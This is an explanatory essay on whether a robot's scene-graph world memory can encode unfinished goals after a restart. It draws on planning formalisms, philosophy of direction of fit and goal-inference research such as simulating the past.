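# Can a Robot's Memory of the World Carry Unfinished Goals?

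## What does a robot's world memory record, and what is an unfinished goal?

A robot's world memory is its record of the places it works in, the objects it has found there and the state of those objects. It might record which cupboard holds the cups, which drawer is locked and which plates are dirty. The robot keeps this record when a job ends and reads it when the next one begins. A camera shows only what is in front of it at that moment, so engineers build such records so that a robot that found a drawer locked on Monday should not have to try it again on Tuesday.

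Much of what a robot's world memory records is the result of work. For example, plates are in an open dishwasher because someone was loading or unloading it. On one view, the record of a half-done job also contains its goal, so a robot with a good enough record, and planning software that has no goals of its own, could work out which job was interrupted and finish it without being asked again. The opposite view is that a list of where the plates are contains no information about where they should be.

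### Nodes, edges and object states

A common form of world memory is the scene graph, in which nodes stand for rooms and objects and edges stand for relations such as "on" or "in". *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (Ray, Arkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the graph as a stack of layers, with single objects near the bottom and rooms or outdoor regions at the top. Edges within a layer give relative position, and edges between layers give containment. One of the paper's graphs, for an outdoor area of roughly a kilometre, has 314 objects, 15,944 places and 124 regions. Writing it out in full for a language model would take about seventeen million tokens (word fragments).

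Nodes also carry object states, which are properties that can change, such as open or closed, on or off, dirty, or count = 6. Systems often get these states from vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, according to *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments Based On Factor And Scene Graphs* (2026). Containment edges help a robot find items that are out of sight, according to the same review. If a person puts an item in a drawer and shuts it, the edge from drawer to item stays in the graph, so the robot can still go to the drawer.

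The small scene graph below shows an invented kitchen at 21:40. This kitchen is the example throughout. The system's confidence in each entry runs from 0 to 1.

| Node | Relation | Object state | Confidence | Last seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen_1 | (room) | – | 1.00 | 21:40 |
| dishwasher_1 | in kitchen_1 | open, not running | 0.98 | 21:39 |
| plate_1 to plate_3 | in dishwasher_1 | dirty | 0.93 | 21:39 |
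| counter_1 | in kitchen_1 | – | 0.99 | 21:39 |
| plate_4 to plate_8 | on counter_1 | dirty | 0.95 | 21:39 |
| shelf_1 | in kitchen_1 | places = 12, count = 6 | 0.99 | 21:39 |
| jar_1 to jar_6 | on shelf_1 | sealed | 0.96 | 21:39 |
| box_1 | in kitchen_1, near shelf_1 | open, count = 6 | 0.97 | 21:39 |
| jar_7 to jar_12 | in box_1 | sealed | 0.94 | 21:39 |
| robot_1 | in kitchen_1, near counter_1 | gripper empty | 1.00 | 21:40 |

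That is 26 nodes. A working system would add coordinates to each object, and probably a photograph.

### How the record keeps up with the room

A scene graph changes when the robot sees something or does something. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles both in Thea, a system in which a language model runs a robot by calling its skills one at a time. New camera and depth images update the positions, confidence values and last-seen times of the objects in Thea's graph. A typical node for a cup holds an identity number, a label, the cup's centre and size in space, a confidence of 1.0, a last-seen time and a link to a picture.

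Updates from actions are checked more strictly. Each skill comes with a post-condition, a few sentences describing what the world should look like if the skill worked. After a manipulation, a separate vision-language model compares the current camera view with that description, and the graph changes only if the model finds a match. Suppose the robot lifts plate_4 off the counter. A confirmed pick-up deletes "plate_4 on counter_1" and adds "robot_1 holding plate_4". A confirmed placement then replaces "robot_1 holding plate_4" with "plate_4 in dishwasher_1". *VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar method for factory robots and treats each action as a database transaction, so if the gripper slips, the record reverts to its previous state.

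Wang and colleagues tested their checker on 90 moments from three robots, split evenly among successful actions, failed actions and actions still under way. It was right 93.3% of the time. In all six mistakes, it reported success when the action had failed (two cases) or was still under way (four cases). A graph can therefore list a plate as loaded when it is on the floor. The sample is small, but the errors on unfinished actions could make it harder to identify an interrupted job from the graph.

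Disappearance is harder to record than arrival, because an object the detector misses may be hidden behind a pan. In *PBD-AG*, Bao, Dong and colleagues (2026) count a miss against an object only if its stored position is within the camera's view and nothing is in front of it. Their system stores the probability *p* that an object exists as log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It adds 1.0 for an ordinary sighting, subtracts 0.70 for a miss that counts, and removes the object once *p* is at or below 0.12 after at least three such misses. It would remove a jar at *p* = 0.72, the lowest value at which it publishes a node, on the fifth consecutive miss that counts.

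Designers also differ on what happens to old values. The household system in *MessyMem* (Banwasi, Muckelroy and colleagues, 2026) overwrites older values with newer ones but keeps earlier photographs. Bao and colleagues keep an ordered log of events such as "add", "move" and "remove". Such a log could show which way the jars were being moved. The kitchen graph has no log, only current values and last-seen times. The times don't show the direction either, because a single camera sweep at 21:39 captured all twelve jars.

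### What a planner needs, and what the graph gives it

Classical planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, starts from a set of possible states, a set of actions, a starting state *s*₀ and a goal condition *g*. The goal condition is a statement about the world that the task should make true. Each action has preconditions and effects, so one can write γ(*s*, *a*) for the state that results when the robot does action *a* in state *s*. A plan is a list of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. Applying them in turn gives

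*s*₁ = γ(*s*₀, *a*₁), *s*₂ = γ(*s*₁, *a*₂), …, *s*ₙ = γ(*s*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ),

and the plan solves the problem if *g* holds in *s*ₙ.

Agia (2021), in *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-driven 3D Perception and Planning*, notes that the goal condition can constrain just some properties of some objects. In the kitchen, *g* might be "plates 1 to 8 are in dishwasher_1", which lets the jars be anywhere. At 21:40, three of the eight plates are already in the dishwasher, so the robot needs five pick-ups and five placements, plus the driving in between.

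The scene graph supplies the objects and their relations, and therefore the starting state. The actions come from the robot's library of skills. Knowing the starting state can save the robot some work. In an example from *Analytic Concept-Centric Memory for Agentic Embodied Manipulation* (2026), an agent whose memory already lists the microwave door as open should skip the step of opening it. But the agent was putting something in the microwave because of an instruction, which it received separately from its memory.

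Other systems also keep the goal separate from the memory of the world. Ray and colleagues have a language model turn a user's sentence into a goal condition, so that "Pick up the bag" becomes (HOLDING BAG1). The name BAG1 comes from the graph, but the requirement to hold the bag comes from the sentence. A prompt in *UniPlan* (2026) for writing planning problems has one slot for the task instruction and another for the scene graph, which provides the objects and initial facts. Banwasi and colleagues likewise give their planner the goal in a separate field. Their memory clearly improved performance. Over 25 household tasks and more than three hours in simulation, the full system reached 80.0% task progress, against 49.1% for a graph with only labels and positions. Because all 25 tasks were given as instructions, the trial measured how well memory helps a robot do what somebody has asked. It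 did not test whether the robot could have worked out the request for itself.

BEHAVIOR, a library of 1,000 household activities for robots, also clearly separates goals from the state of the world, listing each task's objects, initial conditions and goal conditions under separate headings. The task *putting dirty dishes in sink 0* begins with dirty bowls and plates in a dining room, and its goal is to have them in the kitchen sink. The task *washing plates 0* also begins with dirty plates, but its goal is to wash them. Similar starting conditions can therefore have different goals. Listing goals separately is a convention for writing problems down, and it doesn't prove that nobody could recover the goal from the rest of the file, but it does mean that present systems are not built to try.

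A goal-agnostic planner has no built-in goal and finds actions for whatever goal condition it is given. Agia describes classical planners this way and says they work off the shelf on any problem in the standard format, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Given the goal "all jars on shelf_1", such a planner returns six transfers from box to shelf, and given "all jars in box_1", it returns six the other way. If the goal condition is empty, every state satisfies it, so the shortest solution is to do nothing.

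### Episodes, standing rules and task records

An episode is one bounded run of a robot policy, the program that picks the robot's actions. When an episode ends, the system clears its working memory but keeps the world memory. This clearing matters for robots that their makers intend only for bounded jobs, because a goal erased with the episode cannot influence what the robot does later. If the robot can recover the goal from its world memory, the goal can outlast the episode, and the makers have to consider the world memory as well as the robot's instructions.

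Standing rules and task records can also shape what a robot does after a restart. A standing rule is a fixed instruction in the robot's program that links a kind of state to an action, such as "if a dish is dirty, wash it". Banwasi and colleagues have something close to one in their simulation planner, which must follow every step that opens a container with a step that closes it, whatever the user asked for. A task record explicitly stores what somebody asked for, who asked, and what is done, pending or cancelled. Several systems keep a partial task record alongside the scene graph. Thea's version holds the current goal, the phase and a timeline, and the system resets it at the start of each task.

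### The kitchen at 07:00

At 21:40 the robot loses power. At 07:00 it restarts with the graph in the table and no task record.

An unfinished goal here is a goal condition that the robot was working towards when it stopped, that does not yet hold, and that nobody has withdrawn. Anyone who already knows the condition can use the graph to check whether it holds, but the graph does not record what the robot was working towards or whether someone has since withdrawn the goal.

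With three dirty plates in the dishwasher and five more waiting, the obvious guess is that somebody was loading it. But the dishwasher may have broken down, and the robot may have been taking the plates back out to wash them by hand. For the jars, there is no obvious guess. If the job was to fill the shelf, six jars still have to go up. If the job was to clear it, six still have to come down. If somebody wanted half the jars on the shelf and half in the box, the job is finished and the robot should leave them alone. A wrong choice is worse than a delay, because a robot that clears a shelf it should have filled then has twelve jars to put up instead of six.

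Whether the graph "carries" the goal through the night depends on what "carries" means. It could mean that the memory stores the goal as a task record does, with an entry for "all jars on shelf_1" marked as something to bring about. No line of the table has that form. "Places = 12", though it may look like a target, is a fact about the shelf and was just as true when the shelf was empty.

A weaker claim is that the memory is evidence of the goal. Dirty plates in an open dishwasher are more likely if someone was loading it than if someone was emptying it. Such evidence can be strong or weak, and using it requires background knowledge, here about kitchens, that the graph does not contain. The jars provide very little evidence, because a robot filling the shelf one jar at a time and a robot clearing it one jar at a time both reach the state with six jars on the shelf and six off it exactly once.

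The memory may also trigger behaviour that completes a goal the robot neither stores nor infers. A robot with a standing rule to put any dirty plate it finds into the dishwasher would load the five plates before breakfast, as if it had remembered the job. It would also load them if the unfinished job had been to take them out. Similarly, a rule to move jars from the box to any free place on the shelf would finish the filling job but undo the clearing job, because the graph at 07:00 is the same on both mornings.

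## Can a record of facts hold an objective?

The first argument against world memory carrying goals is that a planner needs a goal condition, which the scene graph does not supply. In the standard planning format, as Agia describes it, a domain file lists the object types, the predicates (properties and relations that can hold) and the actions. A second file has a separate entry for the goal condition, so an engineer can change the goal without changing any fact about the kitchen.

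One graph of facts can serve several goals at once. In *Language-Grounded Hierarchical Planning and Execution with Multi-Robot 3D Scene Graphs* (2025), a team of robots shares a single scene graph. A language model uses a human operator's command and a text description of the graph to write a separate goal for each robot.

### Counting the goals that fit one graph

The kitchen has eight plates and twelve jars. Suppose the graph holds one yes/no fact about each: whether the plate is in dishwasher_1, or whether the jar is on shelf_1. At 21:40, nine of these 20 facts are true (three plates in, six jars up) and eleven are false. A goal condition can require a fact to be true, require it to be false or leave it open, so the number of possible goals is

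3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401.

A goal picks out a set of states, and reaching any one of them completes the task, as Ray and colleagues explain. The 21:40 state is in that set if the goal leaves each fact open or requires the value it already has. That gives two options per fact, so the present state already satisfies

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 goals,

or about 0.03% of the total. The other 3,485,735,825 goals do not yet hold, and the graph rules out none of them as the one the robot was pursuing. It doesn't rule out the satisfied goals either, because the robot may have finished its job just before the power failed.

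Rearranging the plates and jars would not help, since every state satisfies exactly 2²⁰ goals. Engineers could not solve the problem by agreeing on a code in which each arrangement of the kitchen stands for a goal, because there are only 1,048,576 arrangements for 3,486,784,401 goals. Each arrangement would have to stand for about 3,325 goals on average.

The count overstates the practical difficulty because many goals call for the same work. For example, 32,768 goals require the robot to put the last five plates in the dishwasher and require no other changes. They differ only in which of the other 15 facts they protect. Grouping the goals by the changes they require gives 1,048,576 different lists, one of which is empty.

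Nobody would set most of these goals, such as having plates 2 and 7 in the dishwasher and jar 9 off the shelf. Anyone who knows kitchens would ignore them, and might narrow the list further by asking how the scene arose. If a household only ever gave 16 different orders, 20 facts could in principle be enough to tell them apart. The argument therefore proves only that the facts do not logically imply a goal, and a robot with other knowledge might still guess well.

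### The shopper and the detective

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave a classic account of the difference between a record and an order in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but they differ in what should happen when a list and the basket disagree. If butter is on both lists but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should change his list. Philosophers now call this difference "direction of fit" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) calls the shopper's list directive and the detective's list descriptive.

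A scene graph works like the detective's list. If the graph has plate_4 on the counter and the camera shows it on the floor, the software changes the graph. A task record with the line "plate_4 in dishwasher_1, pending" works like the shopper's list. The robot should put the plate in the dishwasher, and the line should stay until it has.

A goal is hard to keep among the facts because the software corrects any entry that doesn't match what the camera shows. Suppose an engineer stored the goal "plate_4 in dishwasher_1" as an ordinary entry in the graph. The camera would show the plate on the counter, and the software would change the entry to match. The robot would lose the goal because it hadn't yet put the plate away.

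Direction of fit is also central to an argument for the Humean view of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume, which holds that belief alone does not move anyone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the argument as follows: a belief has to respond to evidence, so contrary facts count against it, while a desire can persist despite contrary facts because it aims to change them. According to the argument, no single mental state can do both. An essay on the blog Fake Nous, also called *Moral Motivation*, rejects the Humean view but illustrates its appeal with a traveller at Union Station who believes that the airport train is about to leave. That belief gives the traveller no reason to board or stay on the platform unless getting to the airport is good or bad.

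Opponents reply that some beliefs do motivate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some argue that a single mental state can have both directions of fit if each applies to a different proposition. For example, a virtuous person's state might be both a belief that an outcome *ought* to happen and a desire for it to happen. The contrast between belief and desire is also less clear than the argument suggests, since a basketball fan may stop wanting a team to win as soon as it falls behind.

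But even if the opponents were right, that wouldn't show that the kitchen graph can hold an objective. The beliefs they say can motivate are about what one ought to do, and no row of the graph has that form. An entry such as "plates 4 to 8 ought to be in dishwasher_1" would be a task record under another name. The comparison concerns what the software does when an entry doesn't match the world, so it doesn't depend on whether robots have beliefs or desires.

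### One list, two uses

Anscombe's example also provides a reply to the claim that a record of facts cannot hold an objective. The two lists can have the same words in the same order, so the words cannot make one of them a set of instructions. If the detective dropped his list and somebody else took it to the shops to buy everything on it, it would become a shopping list.

Millikan defines directive and descriptive representations by how they serve their users. A representation is directive if its function is to guide its user into making it true. A description must be true for its user to succeed by relying on it. For example, someone who goes to the hall closet for an umbrella to avoid getting wet needs the umbrella to be there.

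A record of facts can hold an objective if someone uses it as one. Planning software makes this easy because it describes initial states and goals with the same predicates. An engineer could save the graph of a tidy kitchen on Sunday and paste its facts into the goal field on Monday. The planner would then return the actions needed to restore Sunday's arrangement.

This does not help the robot at 07:00, whose software reads the graph as a starting state. If the software also used the 21:40 graph as the goal, the goal would already be met and the plan would be empty. If it used a graph from 18:00, before anyone had touched the dishwasher, the robot would take three plates out. The robot needs the arrangement that the interrupted job was going to produce. No saved graph shows that arrangement unless the kitchen has been in it before, and even then the robot needs some way to pick out the right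 graph.

A directive entry may also fall short of being a goal. Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that a state which shapes behaviour represents an outcome only if it can bring about that outcome through different behaviours. A state that works through only one behaviour is a "trigger". Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, so the intention represents an outcome. A nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract is a trigger.

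A goal condition in a planner passes this test. Given the goal "plates 1 to 8 in dishwasher_1", the planner will add a step to open the dishwasher if it is shut, or a trip to the table if plate_6 is there. A label that always triggers the same movement fails the test.

Ward also requires the state's contribution to be specific, which roughly means that small changes in the state should produce small changes in the outcome. Parts of the brain that maintain balance, for example, help a person throw a ball but do not represent the throw. Likewise, most entries in the kitchen graph can affect a task without representing it. The position of counter_1 would affect how the robot loads the plates, but it would affect unloading just as much.

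### Labels that contain a standard

A scene graph is often less neutral than a detective's list, and this is the best evidence for the view that a record of facts can hold an objective. Words like "dirty" and "half-stocked" compare a thing with a standard. A dirty plate has more on it than a clean one would, and a half-stocked shelf holds half of what it could or should.

The standard for a shelf might be its capacity or, in a shop, a planogram, which is a chart of which products belong on which shelf and in what quantity. The same six jars can therefore get very different labels depending on the standard.

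| Standard for shelf_1 | Jars at the standard | Label for six jars | Change needed to meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 12 | half-stocked | add 6 |
| Planogram for a popular product | 8 | three-quarters stocked | add 2 |
| Planogram for a slow seller | 6 | fully stocked | none |
| Planogram after the shop drops the product | 0 | overstocked | remove 6 |

A label can reveal the standard behind it. If the memory stores both "half-stocked" and "count = 6", anyone can divide 6 by one half and get 12, which can't be worked out from the count alone. But the label doesn't show whether 12 is a target or just a limit. A planogram sets a target, since shop staff change the shelf to match it, but a capacity does not. A car's fuel gauge can read "half full" for days without anyone having asked for more petrol. In the kitchen, shelf_1 has exactly 12 places, so "half-stocked" would probably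 be a comparison with capacity.

"Dirty" suggests a preference more strongly. Millikan discusses "thick" concepts such as *rude* and *graceful*, which seem to both describe a thing and prescribe an attitude towards it. "Dirty" could plausibly be one too, because people who hear that a plate is dirty generally won't want to eat from it. But Millikan is tentative about thick concepts, and an attitude is much less specific than a task. The two BEHAVIOR activities, washing plates and merely putting them in a sink, both fit a general preference for clean plates, so we can't tell from the preference which job a robot was doing.

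### Signals that describe and direct at once

Some representations combine a fact with an instruction. Millikan calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One example is the call a hen gives its chicks when it finds food. The call is descriptive, because it works properly only if there is food there. It is also directive, because its function is to make the chicks come and eat. The call leads straight to the action, so the chicks don't have to form a belief about where the food is, combine it with a desire to eat and then work out what to do.

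Honeybees are a closer parallel to a robot with a map. A returning bee's dance shows other bees where to find nectar. Millikan cites evidence that bees have an inner map and that the dance causes them to mark the nectar's location on it. If bees only ever use such a mark to fly to the nectar, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation.

The entry "dirty" could work the same way in a simple robot. If the robot's software only uses the entry to carry the plate to the dishwasher, the entry is directive as well as descriptive. It would also survive a power cut, along with the rest of the map. World memory can therefore hold something directive without a task record, as long as the rest of the software uses the entry only in that way.

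A goal-agnostic planner might use a record that a plate is dirty to avoid that plate when setting the table, to estimate how full the dishwasher will be, or to choose plates to show a hygiene inspector. Because the record has so many possible uses, it does not direct the robot towards any one of them.

Millikan's theory supports this distinction. Millikan holds that pure descriptions are ultimately useless until they combine with representations of goals, and that storing information with no immediate use takes a more sophisticated mind than a chick's. A robot that joins a lasting map to a goal-agnostic planner has the more sophisticated arrangement. Separating facts from goals makes it more flexible, but also means that someone must supply the goals. In the simpler robot, a standing rule that acts on the label provides the instruction.

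### Graphs that already contain part of the task

Even a graph with neutral labels can reveal a task through what it includes. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) examines how AI researchers usually separate facts from goals in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. To train a chess program, for instance, a designer specifies a state, such as the positions of the pieces and whose turn it is, and separately specifies a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. The same description of the board would work for a program rewarded for losing.

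Amir and colleagues propose instead that an agent's goals determine which situations it distinguishes. Someone crossing a busy road needs to track the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to know which taxis are free. If they are right, a record of pedestrian signals that doesn't mention taxis is some evidence that its owner wanted to cross the road.

Some robot builders deliberately select a graph's contents this way. In *Expanding Spatial and Temporal Context for Robotic Imitation Learning With Scene Graphs*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2026) give a language model a description of the task and ask it for the important nouns. An object detector then looks for matching objects, and only those become nodes. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot opens a microwave, fetches a cup of tea and puts it inside. The graph for such a task would contain the cup and the microwave but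 not the toaster or the chairs.

This filter can greatly reduce the number of possible goals. Suppose a planner could read two facts from the graph, whether the cup is in the microwave and whether the door is open. There would be 3² = 9 possible goals, compared with almost 3.5 billion in the kitchen. If the cup is outside and the door is open, four of the nine already hold and five remain. The same two nodes could come from a task to heat a drink, as most people would guess, or from the task "take the cup out of the microwave", which the robot would already have finished.

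The nodes are evidence about the goal only because the instruction determined which objects to include. Qian and colleagues also start the graph from the first image of each episode, so it is not a lasting memory. Their robot acts on the graph without a separate goal field, but its policy still encodes goals because it learned what to do with cups and microwaves from 400 scripted demonstrations of each simulated task. A prompt in *UniPlan* for one of the comparison systems also specifies a "pruned, task-relevant" graph. An engineer who saved that graph for the next session would also save a clue to the instruction.

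Task content can also enter the record as notes. *GraphPad* (Ali, Nair et al., 2025) gives each object in a scene graph a blank notes field, which a vision-language model fills in while answering a question about a recorded scene. In one example, the question is about a white object above a television. The model examines another image, identifies an air conditioner and adds it to both the graph and the notes. Someone who read those notes later could probably infer the question.

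Designers have a reason to accept this kind of leak because it improves performance. Ali and colleagues found that letting the model edit the memory after examining whole images raised accuracy from 46.9% to 50.5% on a set of 184 questions. The gain is modest, and the test involved answering questions rather than moving objects. Still, it suggests that useful robot maps will often contain traces of the jobs robots used them for.

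### Edges that state an intention

The clearest case of goals entering a record of facts is a graph with an explicit place for them. *Concept-Guided Exploration* (Zapata, Pérez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that explores a building and records rooms, walls, corners and doors. Several programs share the robot's working graph. To give the robot a task, a program adds a "has_intention" edge from the robot to the target. The edge's attributes give the status of the mission.

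For example, when the door program detects a possible new door, it adds a provisional door node and an intention edge pointing to it. This edge is a request, which a mission-monitoring program compares with the robot's current high-level task. If it approves the request, another program drives the robot to a point one metre from the door's centre. Once the robot has collected enough measurements, the door becomes a permanent part of the graph.

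If a designer had chosen to save the whole working graph and the power failed during the drive, the robot would restart with an edge pointing at an unfinished job. That edge would be a stored goal in the full sense, because the robot's programs use it to decide what to do. But the goal would be in the graph only because a program had written it there as a goal, not because it followed from the positions of the walls and doors. In effect, the designer would have put a small task record inside the world memory.

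Even a surviving intention edge might belong to a job that the mission monitor never approved, unless its status attributes show otherwise. The edge starts as a request, and the monitor can refuse it or withdraw permission later. It also records only a local aim, such as visiting a door, while the monitor sets priorities according to a wider task.

Zapata and colleagues use another kind of node that could be mistaken for a goal. After confirming a door, the system attaches a node showing that the robot can cross it. Psychologists call such an opportunity for action an affordance. Millikan argues that perceiving an affordance is partly directive, because representing possible actions serves no purpose unless it sometimes leads to action. But the robot adds a crossing node to every door it confirms. After a restart, those nodes would show which doors the robot could cross, but not which one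 it had been heading for.

### A relabelling test

A tester could check whether a robot's goal comes from its facts by replacing suggestive labels with neutral ones. In the kitchen, "dirty" would become a measurement such as "residue = 0.8 g", and in a shop, "half-stocked" would become "6 jars". The tester would also delete intention edges and task notes, and put back any objects that a task filter had left out. Keeping the rest of the software the same, the tester would then restart the robot with each version of the memory and compare what it did.

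| Software | With the original memory | With the neutral memory | Where the goal came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-agnostic planner with no goal | does nothing | does nothing | there was none |
| Goal-agnostic planner with the goal "plates 1 to 8 in dishwasher_1" | loads five plates | loads five plates | the goal field |
| Standing rule "if a plate is dirty, load it" | loads five plates | does nothing | the rule |
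| Program that carries out intention edges, with an edge to plate_4 | picks up plate_4 | does nothing | the edge |

These outcomes follow from how each program works, and the first row matters most for the robot at 07:00. A goal-agnostic planner does nothing in response to the word "dirty" because it attaches no preference to that word. The standing rule stops working because the record no longer contains the word that triggers it. An engineer could repair the rule by writing "if residue is above 0.1 g, load the plate", but would have to choose the 0.1 g threshold, a standard that the word "dirty" had left unstated.

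Researchers already run a similar test on language models that make plans, but they keep the goal in the prompt. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) includes a block-stacking puzzle in which meaningless symbols replace all predicate and action names, so "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3". The model is still asked for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal.

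Some planners rely on familiar words. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning tasks with ordinary names and none with obscure ones. GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with obscure ones. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested models on 35 games, asking them to work out how a game's state would change over several steps. Renaming the symbols lowered performance only mildly overall. Random strings lowered it least, and dictionary words with unrelated meanings lowered it most.

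These experiments measure how names affect reasoning about a problem that someone has already set, not whether a name can supply the problem. They suggest, though, that the relabelling test would be harder to interpret if the robot's planner were a language model. Such a robot might load the plates because it associates "dirty" with washing up. It might still load them after the relabelling, because it knows that residue on a plate is usually food. In either case, the goal would come partly from the model's general knowledge, so the planner would not be goal-agnostic in the strict sense.

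A completely neutral vocabulary may also be impossible. Amir and colleagues draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that people group different objects under one concept because the objects serve the same purpose. On this view, things count as cups because people can drink from them. A thorough tester would then have to rename the cups, the shelf and the dishwasher too.

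A name like "dishwasher" indicates only a general purpose. A robot that knows about kitchens could use it as a good clue to what people usually do with the machine. But the name stays the same when someone is taking the plates out, so it doesn't show what a person is trying to do on a particular evening.

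## How much does a half-finished scene reveal about the goal behind it?

Even with neutral labels, a scene graph shows the results of somebody's actions, and those results are evidence of the goal behind them. Goal inference means working out from evidence which goal an agent was pursuing. Most goal-inference programs need data on some of the agent's actions, such as a few steps towards a door. A robot that restarts at 07:00 can observe only the room as someone left it.

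People often infer goals from half-finished scenes. In their review *Traces of Our Past*, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) divide this ability into noticing that someone has been there, reconstructing what they did, and explaining why. Even young children can judge from a dresser's open and shut drawers whether the person who searched it knew where to look.

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people 23 pictures of a small room with up to three doors, a goal in each of three corners and a pile of cookie crumbs that an unseen walker had dropped. The participants rated how likely it was that the walker had been heading for each corner and had come in by each door. The researchers also built a model that considers every efficient path from a door to a corner and keeps the paths that cross the crumbs.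 Its answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.49 for a simpler model based on how far the crumbs were from the doors and corners.

Those correlations measure agreement between people and a model. They don't show how often either was right, since the pictures had no real walker. The instructions also made the task much easier by telling participants that each walker went straight from a door to one of the three corners, so nobody had to work out whether the walker was going from a corner to a door. The jars in the kitchen pose that problem, because a shelf can start a job full or empty.

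### Simulating the past

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, used a similar idea to help robots learn what people want. In their set-up, a person, Alice, acts in a house for a while, and then someone switches on a robot, which sees only the house as it is at that moment. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), looks for the preferences that would have made Alice most likely to produce that state.

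RLSP represents preferences as a reward function, which gives every state *x* a score:

*r*(*x*) = *θ* · *f*(*x*).

Here *f*(*x*) is a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and *θ* is a list of weights. A negative weight on broken vases means that Alice prefers vases to stay intact.

For any *θ*, the algorithm predicts how Alice would act. It assumes that at step *t* she picks action *a* with a probability π*ₜ*(*a* | *x*, *θ*) that rises exponentially with the total reward she can expect from then on. She therefore nearly always takes an action much better than the rest, and picks almost at random when the options are about equally good.

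A possible past τ is a sequence of states and actions, *x*₀, *a*₀, *x*₁, *a*₁ and so on, that lasts *T* steps and ends in the observed state *x*. Its probability is

*p*(τ | *θ*) = *p*(*x*₀) × ∏ π*ₜ*(*aₜ* | *xₜ*, *θ*) × *P*(*xₜ*₊₁ | *xₜ*, *aₜ*),

where the product runs from *t* = 0 to *T* − 1. In words, it is the chance that Alice started in *x*₀, multiplied at every step by the chance that she chose that action and the chance that the action had that result. Many pasts can end in the same state, so RLSP adds them up:

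*p*(*x* | *θ*) = Σ *p*(τ | *θ*), over all pasts τ that end in *x*.

It then adjusts *θ* in small steps to make ln *p*(*x* | *θ*) as large as possible, with a mild preference for small weights.

How much a scene reveals about a goal depends on what happened before it. In an invented example, Alice can cross a room by two equally short routes, one of which goes through a vase. She breaks the vase on half of her crossings if she doesn't care about it and on 5% if she does. After one crossing, the probability that the vase is intact is 0.5 if she doesn't care and 0.95 if she does, so an intact vase is weak evidence that she cares. After ten crossings, the probabilities are about 0.001 and 0.60, so a vase that looks exactly the same is strong evidence.

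The algorithm needs a lot of information besides the state of the house. It needs the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the world, to separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. A designer has to write the features by hand and supply *T*. The world must also be small enough for a computer to go through every state. Shah and colleagues themselves call known dynamics and hand-written features unrealistic assumptions.

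RLSP also treats the observed state as the last step of Alice's plan, as if she had nothing left to do. This biases the robot towards leaving things alone. Shah and colleagues point out that the inferred reward will very probably be highest in the observed state, so a robot that starts there can often do best by doing nothing. They therefore tested RLSP mostly by adding its inferred reward to a stated reward that left something out.

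### Apples, batteries and vases

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms made of squares. They compared it with a robot that followed only the stated reward and with two robots that also avoided side effects. One lost reward for changing any feature of the room, and the other for making states harder to reach, as breaking a vase does.

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
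|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train as well | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Harvest apples, with no stated task | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep the train powered, when the stated reward includes it | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Keep the train powered, when the stated reward omits it | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
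| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The apple test is the closest match to the kitchen at 07:00. The room has three apple trees and a basket holding two apples. The stated reward is zero, so the robot has been given no task. RLSP gave a positive weight to apples in the basket and a negative weight to apples on the trees, and the robot went on to harvest apples. So a robot can infer a task from the state of the world, at least in a room this simple.

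But in the main version of the test, the robot also knew that the basket had been empty when Alice began. The kitchen robot has no such earlier count. Shah and colleagues then removed this knowledge and treated every starting state as equally likely. The robot put less weight on apples in the basket, because one or both might have been there all along, but it still harvested well.

RLSP could do so because apples in this gridworld never leave the basket. A basket that began with three or more apples could not have ended with two, so RLSP ignored those pasts. In every remaining past where the number changed, it went up. Jars can be put on a shelf or taken off it, so a robot could not use the same reasoning to tell whether someone had been filling the shelf.

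Harvesting has no natural stopping point either. If the only feature for the shelf were the number of jars on it, a positive weight would favor more jars and a negative weight would favor fewer, but no weight could favor exactly six. The designer would have to think of that goal in advance and write a feature for it.

In the battery test, a toy train stops unless it gets a new battery every ten steps. Alice starts with two batteries, and the robot finds one left and the train running. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the last battery even when its stated reward was only for reaching a door. RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since someone who wanted to get rid of them would leave the room in almost the same state as someone who wanted the train to run.

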